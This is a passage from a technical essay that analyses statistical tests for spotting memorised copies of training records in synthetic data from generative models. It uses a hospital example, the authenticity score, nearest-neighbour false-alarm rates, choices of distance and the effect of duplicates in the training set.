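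The weights have little effect on the best cutoff when copies are tight. If the generator in the two-dimensional example copied one training point a thousand times as often as assumed, the best cutoff around that point would grow only from 0.163 to 0.247. An error of the same size in $p'$ has the same effect, because the formula depends on $w$ and $p'$ only through the quotient $w/p'$.

A mistake about the noise is more serious. If the true noise is 0.1 instead of the assumed 0.05, the cutoff of 0.163 misses 27% of copies. In many dimensions the miss rate rises even more abruptly with the noise, because nearly all copies lie at about the same distance from their sources. In an embedding with 2,048 coordinates, a cutoff of about $47\epsilon$ misses 0.5% of copies if the true noise is $\epsilon$, but more than 99.9% if it is just 10% larger.

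Part of the guarantee still holds if the noise has a known upper limit. Fowlie explains that the lemma doesn't generally extend to hypotheses with unknown parameters, since the best test may depend on their values, but that a tester can instead control the largest error rate over all the permitted values. Here, with equal weights and a locally constant $p'$, the miss rate is highest at the largest noise, so a tester who sets the cutoff for that noise will miss no larger a share of copies at any lower level. No other test that keeps its miss rate within the same limit at every permitted noise level has more power, because this test is already the most powerful one at the largest noise.

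But someone has to decide how much a synthetic record can differ from a patient's real record and still count as a copy. The data don't determine this limit, and for the hospital it is a judgement about privacy.

As an alternative, Fowlie describes averaging each density over a chosen distribution of parameter values and taking the ratio of the averages, known as the Bayes factor. A test based on this ratio has the highest average power for a given average error rate. The hospital could use it by averaging over several noise levels. But any real generator has one particular noise level, and the error rates at that level may differ from the averages.

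The authentic density $p'$ is hard to estimate because the tester needs it on a very small scale, around individual training points. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023) address this problem in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*. They count a generated sample as a copy if it falls in some ball, centred on a training point, that meets two conditions. The generator must give the ball at least $\lambda$ times as much probability as the real data distribution does, and the ball must contain at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the real data. The tester chooses $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

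We can easily estimate the probability that the generator assigns to a ball by drawing more samples. The real distribution's probability is harder to estimate because a ball small enough to matter usually contains no training points apart from the one at its centre. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count the points in a larger ball and scale down, assuming that at small scales the probability in a ball is proportional to a fixed power of its radius. They also prove that without some smoothness assumption of this kind, the amount of data needed can be arbitrarily large.

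Their definition compares whole balls, so the choice of $\lambda$ determines how many new samples it includes along with the copies. Suppose half of the generator's output in the two-dimensional example is copies and the other half follows the real data. With $\lambda = 20$, the ball around an isolated training point has a radius of about 0.16, almost the same as the best cutoff. With $\lambda = 2$, the radius is 0.58, and most of the ball is farther from the training point than any copy would be.

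Alaa and colleagues introduce the bit $a_j$ as "an alternative sufficient statistic with a known probability distribution". A statistic is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the sample about which hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio can be computed from the statistic alone.

The bit doesn't meet this condition. Two samples at distances of 0.01 and 0.5 from a training point with a local spacing of 0.89 both have $a_j = 1$, so the bit can't distinguish them. In the example, though, the first is nearly 200 times as probable under copying as under authenticity, and the second is $10^{19}$ times as probable under authenticity as under copying. The bit's distribution is also unknown, because the false-alarm rate $q$ depends on $p'$.

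The distance $d$ is sufficient, to a very good approximation, when the weights are equal and $p'$ is constant. Otherwise the tester also needs $w/p'$. The rule computes $d$ to decide whether to flag a record, then discards it. A hospital that already runs the authenticity test could keep the distances and use them to rank its flagged records without further testing.

The lemma applies to the bit alone, but the result is trivial. Among tests that use only $a_j$, flagging samples with $a_j = 1$ has the lowest false-positive rate at that miss rate, if copies have $a_j = 1$ more often than authentic samples do. This gives no reason to prefer the bit to the distance.

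The lemma describes a family of tests, one for each significance level, obtained by adjusting the threshold. The authenticity rule uses a statistic with only two values, so it has one useful threshold and a single pair of error rates. The hospital has to accept whatever pair its data produce.

A test based on one bit can reach other levels only by adding randomness. *Large-scale Multiple Testing* (2023) gives the full form of the lemma, in which the optimal test uses a biased coin toss to decide whenever the ratio exactly equals the threshold. Such ties almost never occur with a continuous distance, but they are common with a bit because every flagged sample has the same ratio. If the hospital in the two-dimensional example had only the bits and wanted to halve the share of authentic records it discards, from 62% to 31%, it would have to pass half of the flagged records at random. It would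 then release about 50% of the copies.

### What survives

One guarantee remains, and it doesn't require the tester to know $p'$ or the weights. Suppose a training point has local spacing $r$ and the noise moves a copy of it by no more than $r/2$. Every other training point is then at least $r/2$ from the copy, so none is closer than the source, and the authenticity rule flags the copy. For a training point with spacing $r$, the miss rate is therefore at most

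$$P\left(\chi^2_D > \frac{r^2}{4\epsilon^2}\right)$$

For a training point with the average spacing of 0.89 in the two-dimensional example, this is less than one in $10^{17}$. The rule misses 0.4% of copies, and nearly all of these are copies of training points with an unusually close neighbour. So the rule almost never misses a near-exact copy of an isolated training point, but it can miss a copy of a point that has a near-duplicate in the training set.

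In many dimensions, the noise must be smaller still. With 2,048 coordinates, the bound stays below 0.5% only if the local spacing is at least about 94 times $\epsilon$. This is stricter than necessary, because in so many dimensions hardly any of the noise points towards a particular neighbour, and the source stays nearest even when a copy has moved well past $r/2$. A spacing of about 47 times $\epsilon$ is closer to what is needed.

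The guarantee covers the training points where it matters most, if the results for diffusion models carry over to other generators. Merger and Goldt explain their finding with a simplified model that places a small ball of probability around each training point. In the limit of many dimensions, the model's output near a given location depends on the expected number of training points within a ball's radius of it. If that number is close to zero, the output there consists of isolated peaks on single training points. If it is large, the balls overlap and the model fills in the space between the points.

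In the hospital's data, the isolated training points are patients with rare combinations of age, stage and treatment. They are probably the easiest to recognise and, on this evidence, the most likely to be copied. The authenticity rule will almost always flag a near-exact copy of one of them. But the rule's cutoff is also widest around these patients, so it is likely to flag a genuinely new patient with a rare combination too, as record Z may be.

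### From one sample to ten thousand

Even the best test in the example controls only how often it errs on copies and how often it errs on authentic samples. The hospital wants to know something else, which is how likely a flagged record is to be a copy. That also depends on how common copies are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged sample is a copy are

$$\frac{1-A}{A}\cdot\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{copy})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{authentic})}$$

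where $A$ is the share of authentic samples in the generator's output. Suppose the hospital generates 10,000 records, 100 of which are copies. The best test, with its cutoff at 0.163, flags nearly all of the copies and about 259 authentic records, so only 28% of the flagged records are copies. The authenticity rule flags more than 6,000 authentic records, and fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. If half of the records were copies, the same two tests would be right about 97% and 62% of the time. *PRIVET* (2025) criticises the authenticity score on similar grounds, because it labels each sample without allowing for those that land near a training point by chance.

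The lemma concerns a single decision, so it doesn't settle how to judge 10,000 records together. With many decisions, neither "false discovery" nor "power" has a single agreed meaning, as *Optimal and Maximin Procedures for Multiple Testing Problems* (2018) notes, so the tester has to choose what to optimise. Storey (2005), in *The Optimal Discovery Procedure*, chose to maximise the expected number of true positives for a given expected number of false positives, and found that applying the best single test to each case separately can fall short of that maximum.

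In Storey's example, there are eight measurements, each from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the task is to identify which come from a curve with a nonzero mean. The usual test ranks a measurement of −2.3 as stronger evidence than one of 2.2 because it is farther from zero. Storey's procedure reverses the order because three of the four nonzero means are positive, which makes a positive measurement stronger evidence. It ranks measurements by the sum of the alternative densities of all the cases divided by the sum of their null densities.

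In the mixture model every generated record has the same two densities, so Storey's ratio ranks the records in the same order as the ordinary ratio. This holds only if the tester knows those densities. When the weights are unknown, the other records provide information about them that a test of one record at a time does not use. Suppose the hospital in the two-dimensional example has 10,000 patients, generates 10,000 records, and finds five of them within 0.1 of the same patient. A single record at that distance is about 27 times as probable if it is a copy as if it is authentic, which is far from conclusive if copies are rare. But if all the records were authentic, the chance of finding five so close to any one of the 10,000 patients would be less than one in a hundred million.

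## How often the rule flags samples that are not copies

In the two-dimensional example, the authenticity rule flags 62% of authentic samples. When the training set is large, this figure depends on the number of dimensions but not on how the real data are distributed. We can derive it by calculating how often the rule would flag samples from a perfect generator, which draws fresh samples from the same distribution as the real data. Such a generator doesn't copy, so every flag is a false alarm.

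### Mutual nearest neighbours

Let $x$ be a fresh sample and $t$ its nearest training point. The rule flags $x$ if no other training point is closer to $t$ than $x$ is. If we add $x$ to the training set, this happens exactly when $x$ and $t$ are mutual nearest neighbours, meaning that each is the other's nearest neighbour. The false-alarm rate is therefore the probability that a fresh sample belongs to such a pair.

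The smallest case has two training points and one fresh sample. Of any three points, the two closest together are mutual nearest neighbours. The third point is not part of a mutual pair, because its nearest neighbour is closer to the other point. The three points are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them does not change their joint distribution, so the fresh sample is equally likely to be any of the three and the rule flags it two times in three.

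For a large training set, suppose that the training points near $x$ are scattered at random with a constant average density of $\rho$ per unit of volume. The probability $f$ that the rule flags $x$ then follows in four steps:

1. Draw a ball around $x$ whose radius is the distance to $t$. No training point lies inside it. If the ball has volume $v$, a ball of that size contains $u = \rho v$ training points on average and is empty with probability $e^{-u}$.
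2. Draw a second ball of the same radius around $t$. The rule flags $x$ if this ball contains no other training point.
3. The centres are one radius apart, so the balls overlap. Let $c$ be the fraction of each ball's volume that they share. The shared part is already known to be empty, so only the remaining fraction $1-c$ matters, and it is empty with probability $e^{-(1-c)u}$.
4. Average over the possible distances between $x$ and $t$. By step 1, $u$ exceeds any given value with probability $e^{-u}$, so its density is also $e^{-u}$, and

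$$f = \int_0^\infty e^{-u}\, e^{-(1-c)u}\, du = \frac{1}{2-c}$$

The density $\rho$ has dropped out. In one dimension the balls are intervals that share half their length, so $c = 1/2$ and $f = 2/3$. In two dimensions $c = 2/3 - \sqrt{3}/(2\pi)$, or about 0.391, and in three dimensions it is $5/16$. As the number of dimensions grows, the shared fraction shrinks to nothing and $f$ falls towards one half:

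| Dimensions | Shared fraction $c$ | Fresh samples flagged, $f$ | Score of a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.593 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 0.207 | 0.558 | 0.442 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.521 | 0.479 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A perfect generator therefore scores between about 0.33 and 0.5, but Alaa and colleagues' argument for the rule implies a score close to 1.

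The mathematics is much older than the authenticity rule. Clark and Evans worked out the two-dimensional case in a 1955 paper on spatial patterns in biological populations, and Cox extended it to any number of dimensions in 1981. Finch (2008), in *Nearest-Neighbor Graphs*, gives the exact values for one to three dimensions and credits the general closed form to Pickard. Schilling (1986), in *Mutual and Shared Neighbor Probabilities*, showed that the limit is the same for every continuous density, because a large enough sample looks evenly scattered at small scales. Henze, in *On the fraction of random points by specified nearest-neighbour interrelations*, studied such shares for any norm, not only the usual straight-line distance. Bahadır and Ceyhan (2018), in *On the Number of Reflexive and Shared Nearest Neighbor Pairs*, prove that the sample doesn't have to be large in one dimension, since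 $n$ points drawn uniformly from an interval form exactly $n/3$ mutual pairs on average for every $n \geq 3$.

Since $\rho$ drops out of the result, the rule flags fresh samples in sparse regions about as often as in crowded ones. A new patient with an unusual history is farther from the nearest training record, but the training records in that region are also farther apart by the same factor.

The derivation also holds when $x$ does not come from the real distribution, as long as the position of $x$ does not depend on where the individual training points fall and those points are evenly scattered around it. A generator that produces one typical patient over and over would get the same score as a perfect one, on average over possible training sets.

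### What a flag is worth

The rule flags almost every near-exact copy, so a flag multiplies the odds that a sample is a copy by about $1/f$, where $f$ is the fraction of non-copies that the rule flags. This factor is 1.5 in one dimension and 1.6 in two, and it never exceeds 2.

The rule does only slightly better on the earlier example of 100 copies among 10,000 records when the data have many dimensions, where $f$ is one half. A flag raises the odds that a record is a copy from 1:99 to 2:99. The rule flags about 4,950 authentic records instead of more than 6,000, so a hospital that deletes every flagged record still loses half of its authentic ones.

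The authenticity score can't reveal the copies either. With 10,000 records, its expected value is 50% if none are copies and 49.5% if 100 are, and chance alone typically moves it by about half a percentage point.

This changes how to read the scores of 0.38 to 0.61 that Alaa and colleagues reported for COVID-19 records with 25 features. If the formula held for those records, a perfect generator would score about 0.5, and the generators that scored 0.59 and 0.61 would have produced records that lie farther from the training data than new patients do, which is a defect in realism. But patient records contain many yes-or-no features and may not be scattered evenly at small scales, so a perfect generator's score could be quite different. Measuring that score would require applying the rule to real patients whom the generators had never seen.

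### Experiments with known answers

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested 17 measures, including the authenticity score, on images from 41 generators. They also ran two controlled experiments in which they knew how closely the samples followed the training data.

The first experiment used points in a plane. The real distribution was an equal mixture of five bell-shaped clusters. Stein and colleagues drew the centre of each cluster from a standard normal distribution and its variance in each direction from the range 0.01 to 0.09. They took 1,000 training points from this mixture, and then 1,000 points from each of six artificial "models":

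| Model | What it produces | Authenticity score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | fresh points from the real distribution | 41.2% |
| Shrunken | only the five cluster centres | 20.0% |
| Pure copier | training points, chosen at random | 0.0% |
| Underfitted | clusters 1.5 times too wide | 46.6% |
| Underfitted | clusters 3 times too wide | 67.2% |
| Underfitted | clusters 4.5 times too wide | 77.3% |

The formula predicts 37.8% for the perfect model. The measured 41.2% is reasonably close, given that a rate measured on 1,000 samples can be off by a couple of percentage points and that the training data is not evenly scattered at the sparse edges of the clusters.

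Stein and colleagues read any score below 50% as a sign of memorisation, and they conclude that this rule wrongly flags well-trained models. The conclusion is right, but 50% is the wrong benchmark in two dimensions, where a perfect model should score about 38%. The copier scores far below 38%, and the underfitted models score above it because many of their points land outside the clusters, far from any training point.

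The shrunken model's score is weaker evidence than it looks. The model produces only five distinct points, so a score of 20% means the rule flagged four of the five centres. According to the formula, the rule flags each centre with a probability of 62%, whatever the model does elsewhere, so it would flag at least four of the five more than a third of the time. With another draw of training points, the same model could easily have scored 40% or 60%.

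For the second experiment, Stein and colleagues needed realistic images that resembled the training set to a degree they could control. They used a VAE with 62 layers of hidden variables, trained on photographs of faces. To make a new face, the VAE fills in every layer at random. To reconstruct a training photograph, it takes the values of each layer from that photograph. They mixed the two procedures, using the photograph for the layers up to a chosen depth and random values for the rest. At depth 0 the result is a new face, and at depth 41 it almost exactly reproduces the photograph.

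They generated 30,000 faces at each of eight depths and compared them with the 63,000 training photographs. The authenticity score fell steadily from nearly 100% at depth 0 to 20% at depth 41. They take this to confirm that the score responds to memorisation when all the samples move closer to their sources at the same time.

If we count every face at depth 41 as a copy, the rule missed a fifth of them. At depth 0, the score was nearly 100%, well above what the formula gives for fresh real data in any number of dimensions. New faces from a VAE are often unconvincing. When Stein and colleagues asked people to tell generated faces from real photographs, a related VAE fooled them less often than any of the eight other face generators. So part of the fall from nearly 100% to 20% probably reflects the change from poor faces to good ones, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of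 copying.

### Real images and hub points

Stein and colleagues also applied the rule to real images that the generators had not trained on, which measures $f$ directly. They used embeddings from DINOv2, an image network trained without human labels. The test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, scored 72.2%, so the rule flagged 27.8% of them. The validation images of ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, scored 69.8%, so the rule flagged 30.2%. Both rates are below the 50% or more that the formula predicts.

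The formula fails here because of the order of its limits. Schilling fixes the number of dimensions, lets the number of points grow without bound, and only then increases the number of dimensions. However many dimensions there are, each point's nearest neighbour ends up so close that the density hardly changes between the two. Real embeddings have many dimensions and a limited number of points, so the nearest neighbour is not close.

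Suppose that embeddings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,048 coordinates, and that there are 10,000 training points. Two random points are about 64 apart, while a fresh sample is about 61 from its nearest training point. A ball of radius 61 covers much of the data, and the density varies enormously within it.

In such a cloud, a point slightly closer to the centre than most is slightly closer to everything else. Because all distances are so similar, this small difference makes the point, called a hub, the nearest neighbour of a great many samples. A hub's own nearest neighbour is usually another point near the centre, so its local spacing is short. A typical fresh sample is farther out. Its nearest training point is a hub, but it lies outside the hub's local spacing, so the rule does not flag it. For the bell curve with 10,000 training points, a rough calculation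 gives a false-alarm rate of only about 6%.

Hubs are rare under the formula's assumptions. Schilling cites a result that, when the data have many dimensions, the number of points that share a given nearest neighbour follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Under that distribution, only about 2% of points are the nearest neighbour of four or more others.

The same difficulty affects a simpler argument for the limit of one half. Terçariol and Martinez (2017), in *Analytical Results for the Statistical Distribution Related to Memoryless Deterministic Tourist Walk*, study a walker who always moves to the nearest site and gets stuck on reaching a mutual pair. They treat distances in many dimensions as independent. On that assumption, a sample and a particular training point are mutual neighbours if the distance between them is the smallest of the $2n-1$ distances that involve either one, which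 has probability $1/(2n-1)$. The sample could pair with any of $n$ training points, so $f = n/(2n-1)$, which is close to one half for large $n$. But distances to a hub are not independent, because they are all short together.

The CIFAR-10 figure of 27.8% falls between the 6% calculated for the bell curve and the 50% given by the formula. This is plausible if photographs vary in far fewer ways than their embeddings have coordinates. But neither calculation would have predicted the number, so the only reliable way to learn the false-alarm rate in an embedding is to measure it.

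At a false-positive rate of 27.8%, a flag multiplies the odds of copying by 3.6. This is more than the formula allows, but it is still weak evidence. If 100 of 10,000 images were copies, the rule would flag about 2,750 images that are not copies, and only 3.5% of its flags would be correct.

Judged by the score alone, most generators' images are more "authentic" than new photographs. All 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10 scored higher than the real images, with scores from 76.7% to 94.0%, and so did ten of the 11 trained on ImageNet, with scores from 85.5% to 95.0%.

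A high score doesn't consistently indicate poor images, either. In the two-dimensional experiment the score rose as the samples got worse, but on CIFAR-10 the lowest score belongs to the generator RESFLOW, whose images people recognised as fake 91% of the time. PFGM++, whose images fooled people almost half the time, scored 92.0%.

### Correcting the score

When the rule catches every copy, the expected authenticity score is the share of authentic samples times $1-f$. If we know $f$, we can therefore estimate the share of copies, $m$, from the share of generated samples that the rule flags, $F$:

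$$m = \frac{F-f}{1-f}$$

The hospital can measure $f$ by applying the rule to held-out patients, using the same training set and embedding. Suppose it flags 35% of the synthetic records and 27.8% of the held-out patients. The estimated share of copies is then $0.072/0.722$, or about 10%, compared with 35% without the correction.

The correction applies only to the dataset as a whole. About 1,000 of the 3,500 flagged records would be copies, but the estimate doesn't show which ones.

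Sampling error also limits the precision of the estimate. With 10,000 synthetic records and 10,000 held-out patients, the 95% margin of error is nearly two percentage points either way, even if we treat the records as independent. With only 2,000 held-out patients, it grows to almost three points. In both cases, we could not distinguish a true copy rate of 1% from zero.

A more serious problem is that the correction assumes the rule flags a generator's authentic samples as often as it flags real data. This is false for most of the generators that Stein and colleagues tested. For one CIFAR-10 diffusion model, iDDPM-DDIM, the rule flagged only 7.9% of the images, which gives a corrected copy rate of −28%. Yet Stein and colleagues found images from this model that match training photographs almost pixel for pixel. Its other images evidently lie so far from the training set in the embedding that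 the rule rarely flags them, and this lowers the corrected rate by more than the copies raise it.

A hospital could be misled in the same way if 1,000 of its 10,000 synthetic records were exact copies and the other 9,000 were nonsense, far from any patient's record. The rule would flag 10% of the records, giving an authenticity score of 90%, which is higher than the 72.2% score for real held-out data in this example.

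The corrected copy rate can also be too high. The diffusion model DiT-XL-2, run with a setting that makes its pictures more realistic but less varied, was the only ImageNet generator to score below the real validation images. It scored 61.5% against their 69.8%, which gives a corrected copy rate of 12%. But Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that any ImageNet generator reproduced training images pixel for pixel. With the setting turned down, fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL-2's images came close to reproducing the content of a training image. The extra flags more likely arise because the model produces mostly typical pictures, which lie in crowded parts of the embedding.

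Missed copies also bias the estimate. If the rule catches a fraction $s$ of the copies, the denominator should be $s - f$ instead of $1 - f$. With the 80% catch rate from the face experiment, the hospital's estimate of 10% would become about 14%.

The correction is therefore reliable only when the authentic samples are about as realistic and varied as held-out data, and the copies are close enough for the rule to catch nearly all of them. A negative result shows that the first condition has failed, but that condition can also fail when the result is positive.

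Another experiment by Stein and colleagues suggests a better estimate of $f$. They recomputed the authenticity score for the generated CIFAR-10 images, using the test set in place of the training set. The generators had never seen the test images, so a score that mainly measured copying should have risen sharply for the generators that copied most. Instead, the new scores closely followed the old ones. Stein and colleagues conclude that something other than memorisation dominates the score, and suggest that this is the realism of the images.

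The hospital could use the same swap to measure the false-alarm rate on the generator's own output. It would apply the rule to the synthetic records twice, first with the training set and then with a held-out set of the same size, and use the share flagged in the second run as $f$. Unrealistic or repetitive records affect both shares alike, so they no longer distort the difference. The sizes have to match because the false-alarm rate in an embedding can change with the number of points, but a small hospital may not be able to hold out as many patients as it trains on. If the generator is overfitted, its authentic samples tend to fall closer to the training set, so the estimate would still count some of them as copies.

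Some recent work includes a held-out reference from the start. Li and colleagues define the authenticity score for their time-series generator so that it applies in the same way to generated series and held-out real ones. Their results table compares distances instead. On data from electrical transformers, the average distance to the nearest training series was 0.83 for generated series and 0.81 for held-out series. On household energy data, the averages were 2.30 and 2.25.

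They also report a "copy rate", the share of generated series that are closer to their nearest training series than 99% of training series are to their own nearest neighbour. It was 1.2% on the transformer data and 0.8% on the energy data. By construction, about 1% of the training series have a neighbour that close, so a perfect generator would also have a copy rate of about 1%.

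## Choice of distance, and training sets with near-duplicates

Every test described so far depends on a choice of distance between samples. For the same samples and training set, a different distance can change a sample's nearest training point, the local spacing around that point and the test's result.

### Pixel distance

The simplest distance between two images compares them pixel by pixel, but Theis and colleagues showed that it tracks visual similarity poorly. They cropped a 28-by-28-pixel window from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then moved the window down and to the right by one to four pixels. The shifted images look almost the same as the originals, but in their examples a two-pixel shift was enough to change the nearest neighbour. A generator that stored shifted training images would therefore pass a nearest-neighbour test. The problem gets worse as the training set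 grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain an unrelated image that is closer than the original.

Pixel distance can also make unrelated images look like copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) measures it on a scale from 0, for identical images, to 1. Saving an image again as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. The paper reports a search through about a million images, generated by diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, for any within 0.05 of a training image. Nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which are close in pixels because they contain so little detail.

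One generated image of the sky was at a pixel distance of 0.06 from its nearest training image, and about as far from many others. A true copy was 0.07 from its source but more than 0.2 from almost every other training image. Any cutoff on pixel distance that flags the copy would therefore also flag the sky image.

Grey backgrounds also caused false matches among larger images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. Nasr and colleagues cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles, so that a shared background alone could not produce a match.

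### Embeddings

The distance between two images' embeddings can stay small when an edit makes their pixel distance large. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, trained a network called SSCD to match images with edited versions of themselves. On a copy-detection benchmark, it scored 48 percentage points higher than SimCLR, a general-purpose embedding. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, lists edits after which SSCD can still match an image to the original, including flips, large crops, colour shifts and replaced backgrounds. Running SSCD on that dataset after a simpler near-duplicate filter removed another 5.22 million images.

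Majhi and Bagchi measured how much copying pixel distance misses. They generated 1,826 images from prompts known to make Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduce 61 training images. Only 39 of the generated images were pixel-level copies, and they came from just five of the training images. Most of the copying was of layout. With SSCD and a similarity cutoff of 0.5, 39 of the 61 training images had at least one generated match.

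The right similarity cutoff depends on the dataset. *Finding DoRI* (2025) counts a training image as replicated when the SSCD similarity exceeds 0.7. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) uses 0.85, because embryo images look so alike that the 0.6 suggested by earlier work for varied photographs was too low. The researchers chose the new value by editing real images and measuring the SSCD similarity of the results. A hospital with lung scans would have to set its cutoff in a similar way.

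General embeddings have a different weakness. They respond to what an image shows, so two photographs of the same subject can look like near-copies. Nasr and colleagues tried CLIP, an embedding trained to match images with captions, and found it could not reliably identify copies on CIFAR-10. Stein and colleagues ran a small search with DINOv2 on more complex datasets, but could not tell whether the matches were copies. Most were in classes whose training images are all extremely similar.

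SSCD reduces this problem but does not remove it. It gave false matches in *MONET* for images built on a common template. Majhi and Bagchi found that an image generated from an ordinary caption resembles that caption's original photograph more than random photographs do, simply because the caption describes the photograph.

The choice of embedding also affects the authenticity score. Stein and colleagues computed it for the same 13 CIFAR-10 generators in several embeddings. With Inception or SwAV, the generators that copied more tended to have lower scores, as they should. With CLIP or DINOv2, there was no clear relation between copying and the score.

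### Distance in tables

For a table, the hospital has to decide how many months of survival count as much as a year of age. The earlier example with six patients counted one month of survival the same as one year of age, and the authenticity rule flagged record X, which was 1 away from patient 3. If the hospital records survival in years, the result changes. Patients 3 and 4 are the same age and their survival differs by two months, so the local spacing of patient 3 falls from 2 to 0.17. Record X is still 1 away from patient 3, which is now more than the local spacing, so the rule no longer flags it.

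Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, and in this example the rule flags X again. But the result now depends on patients far from X. Adding a 62-year-old who survived for ten years to the training set raises the standard deviation of survival from about 10 months to 39, so every scaled difference in survival shrinks. X is then 0.105 from patient 3, whose local spacing is 0.051, so X passes again.

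Categorical columns need a distance too. A common method gives each drug its own column of zeros and ones. Two records that differ only in the drug are then $\sqrt{2}$ apart. If the hospital standardises age as above, this is the same distance as an age difference of about 15 years. Gower's distance, a common alternative for mixed columns, divides each numerical difference by the column's range and counts any mismatch between categories as 1. A different drug then counts as much as an age difference of 28 years, the whole range. With either method, a real patient's record with the drug changed may look like a new patient. If the hospital wants to treat such a record as a copy, it has to give the drug column less weight.

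Coarse columns have the opposite effect. If the table gives age by decade and survival by year, many different patients have identical rows, so each row's local spacing is zero.

### What duplicates do to the authenticity rule

When a training record appears twice, its local spacing is zero, and the rule flags only exact copies of it. A copy with any added noise is farther from the record than the duplicate is, so the rule classifies it as authentic.

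Near-duplicates cause the same failure when they are closer to each other than a generated copy is to its original. One portrait that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion is 0.031 from its training photograph, and the two look nearly identical. If the training set also contained a JPEG version of the photograph at the typical distance of 0.02, the rule would probably pass the portrait as authentic.

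Near-duplicates are common. Nasr and colleagues found 5,275 near-duplicates to remove from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Medical datasets often contain several records per person. For example, *Synthesis of Ovarian Cancer Multi-Omics Datasets* (Boyenval, Malyutina and colleagues, 2026) used 632 tumour samples from 255 patients. If a sample's nearest neighbour comes from the same patient, the local spacing measures how much one patient's samples vary instead of how much patients differ. A synthetic sample could then closely resemble a patient and still pass the test. A hospital can avoid this by measuring the spacing to the nearest record of a different patient.

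The rule is therefore weakest where copying is most likely. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) added images to a diffusion model's training set and varied how often each was repeated. No image with up to four repeats was copied more than 0.25 times per 100,000 samples. Images with eight repeats were copied between 1.3 and 13.6 times per 100,000 samples, and with 16 or more repeats the model generated every added image. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that a model can memorise a duplicated subset of its training images while still producing new images from the rest.

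Merger and Goldt found that isolated records are also at risk. In *From Modes to Memories*, a single copy of an isolated image could leave a clear trace in the network, but the chance of generating the image from random noise grew with the number of repeats, not with isolation. The risk to unusual images also depends on the model. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual training images from Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and succeeded with three, each of which appeared only once in the training set. They extracted none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion.

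Duplicates can also produce misleading results with a measure that doesn't use distance. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines how much a language model's behaviour on a record depends on having trained on that record. For records with near-duplicates, this dependence was weaker because the near-duplicates also influenced the model's behaviour, but these records were much easier to extract.

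### Removing duplicates first

The hospital can remove duplicates before the test or before training, with different results. Removing them from the list of records used in the test corrects the local spacing without retraining the generator, but this step needs its own distance and cutoff. Too small a cutoff leaves some near-duplicates in the list, while too large a cutoff also removes records of patients who merely resemble others, and the test can then miss copies of those records. It is safer to keep every record when looking for a sample's nearest neighbour, and to skip near-duplicates only when computing the local spacing.

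Removing duplicates before training changes the generator itself. When Nasr and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10 without the 5,275 near-duplicates, the number of training images reproduced in about a million samples fell from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect for models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely tied to duplication.

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) found that even large systems whose makers removed duplicates still produce "template verbatims", which reproduce a training image largely intact. Many training images can share one template, so a duplicate filter may leave them all in, and it is then hard to tell which one a sample copies. Majhi and Bagchi matched images from Stable Diffusion 2 with 164 candidate sources. Of 1,576 generated images, 1,184 copied some candidate, but a test that compared each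 image only with its own presumed source confirmed none.

### Ratios of distances

Many studies of diffusion models use the one-third rule mentioned earlier. If $d_k$ is the distance from a sample to its $k$-th nearest training point, the rule flags the sample when

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} < \frac{1}{3}$$

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, took this cutoff from earlier work, which had found that it agrees with human judgements of copying. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and applied the rule to 10,000 generated images each time. Like Dodson and colleagues, they found that the rule flagged most images after training on 1,000 photographs and none after 50,000. The share was already down to 9% at 5,000. But when they gave each of the 50,000 photographs its own label, the rule flagged more than 65% of the images, so a large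 training set alone doesn't prevent copying.

The one-third rule gives fewer false alarms than the authenticity rule when the data have many dimensions. Suppose the training points are evenly scattered around an authentic sample, and the second-nearest is at distance $d_2$. The nearest point is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $d_2$ around the sample. The chance that it lies within $c\,d_2$ of the sample is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, which is $c^D$ in $D$ dimensions. The one-third rule's false-alarm rate is therefore 11% in two dimensions and about 0.002% in ten, whereas the authenticity rule's rate stays above one half.

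A looser cutoff can lose much of this advantage. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) flags an image if its second-nearest neighbour is at least 1.5 times as far away as its nearest. This cutoff gives a false-alarm rate of 44% in two dimensions and 1.7% in ten.

The choice of second neighbour can also matter. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a model trained on pictures of cars and deer. The second-nearest neighbour of a generated car could be a deer, which made the average distance to the second neighbour fluctuate, so the researchers accepted only second neighbours of the same class.

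For tables, the same quantity is called the nearest neighbour distance ratio. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review from the synthetic-data company Gretel, explains that practitioners usually report the median or 5th percentile of this ratio over all synthetic records, and do the same for the plain distance to the closest record. Such summaries can hide a small number of copies. In two dimensions with evenly scattered data, the median ratio is 0.707 and the 5th percentile is 0.224 if no synthetic records are copies. If 100 of 10,000 are copies, these fall only to about 0.704 and 0.201.

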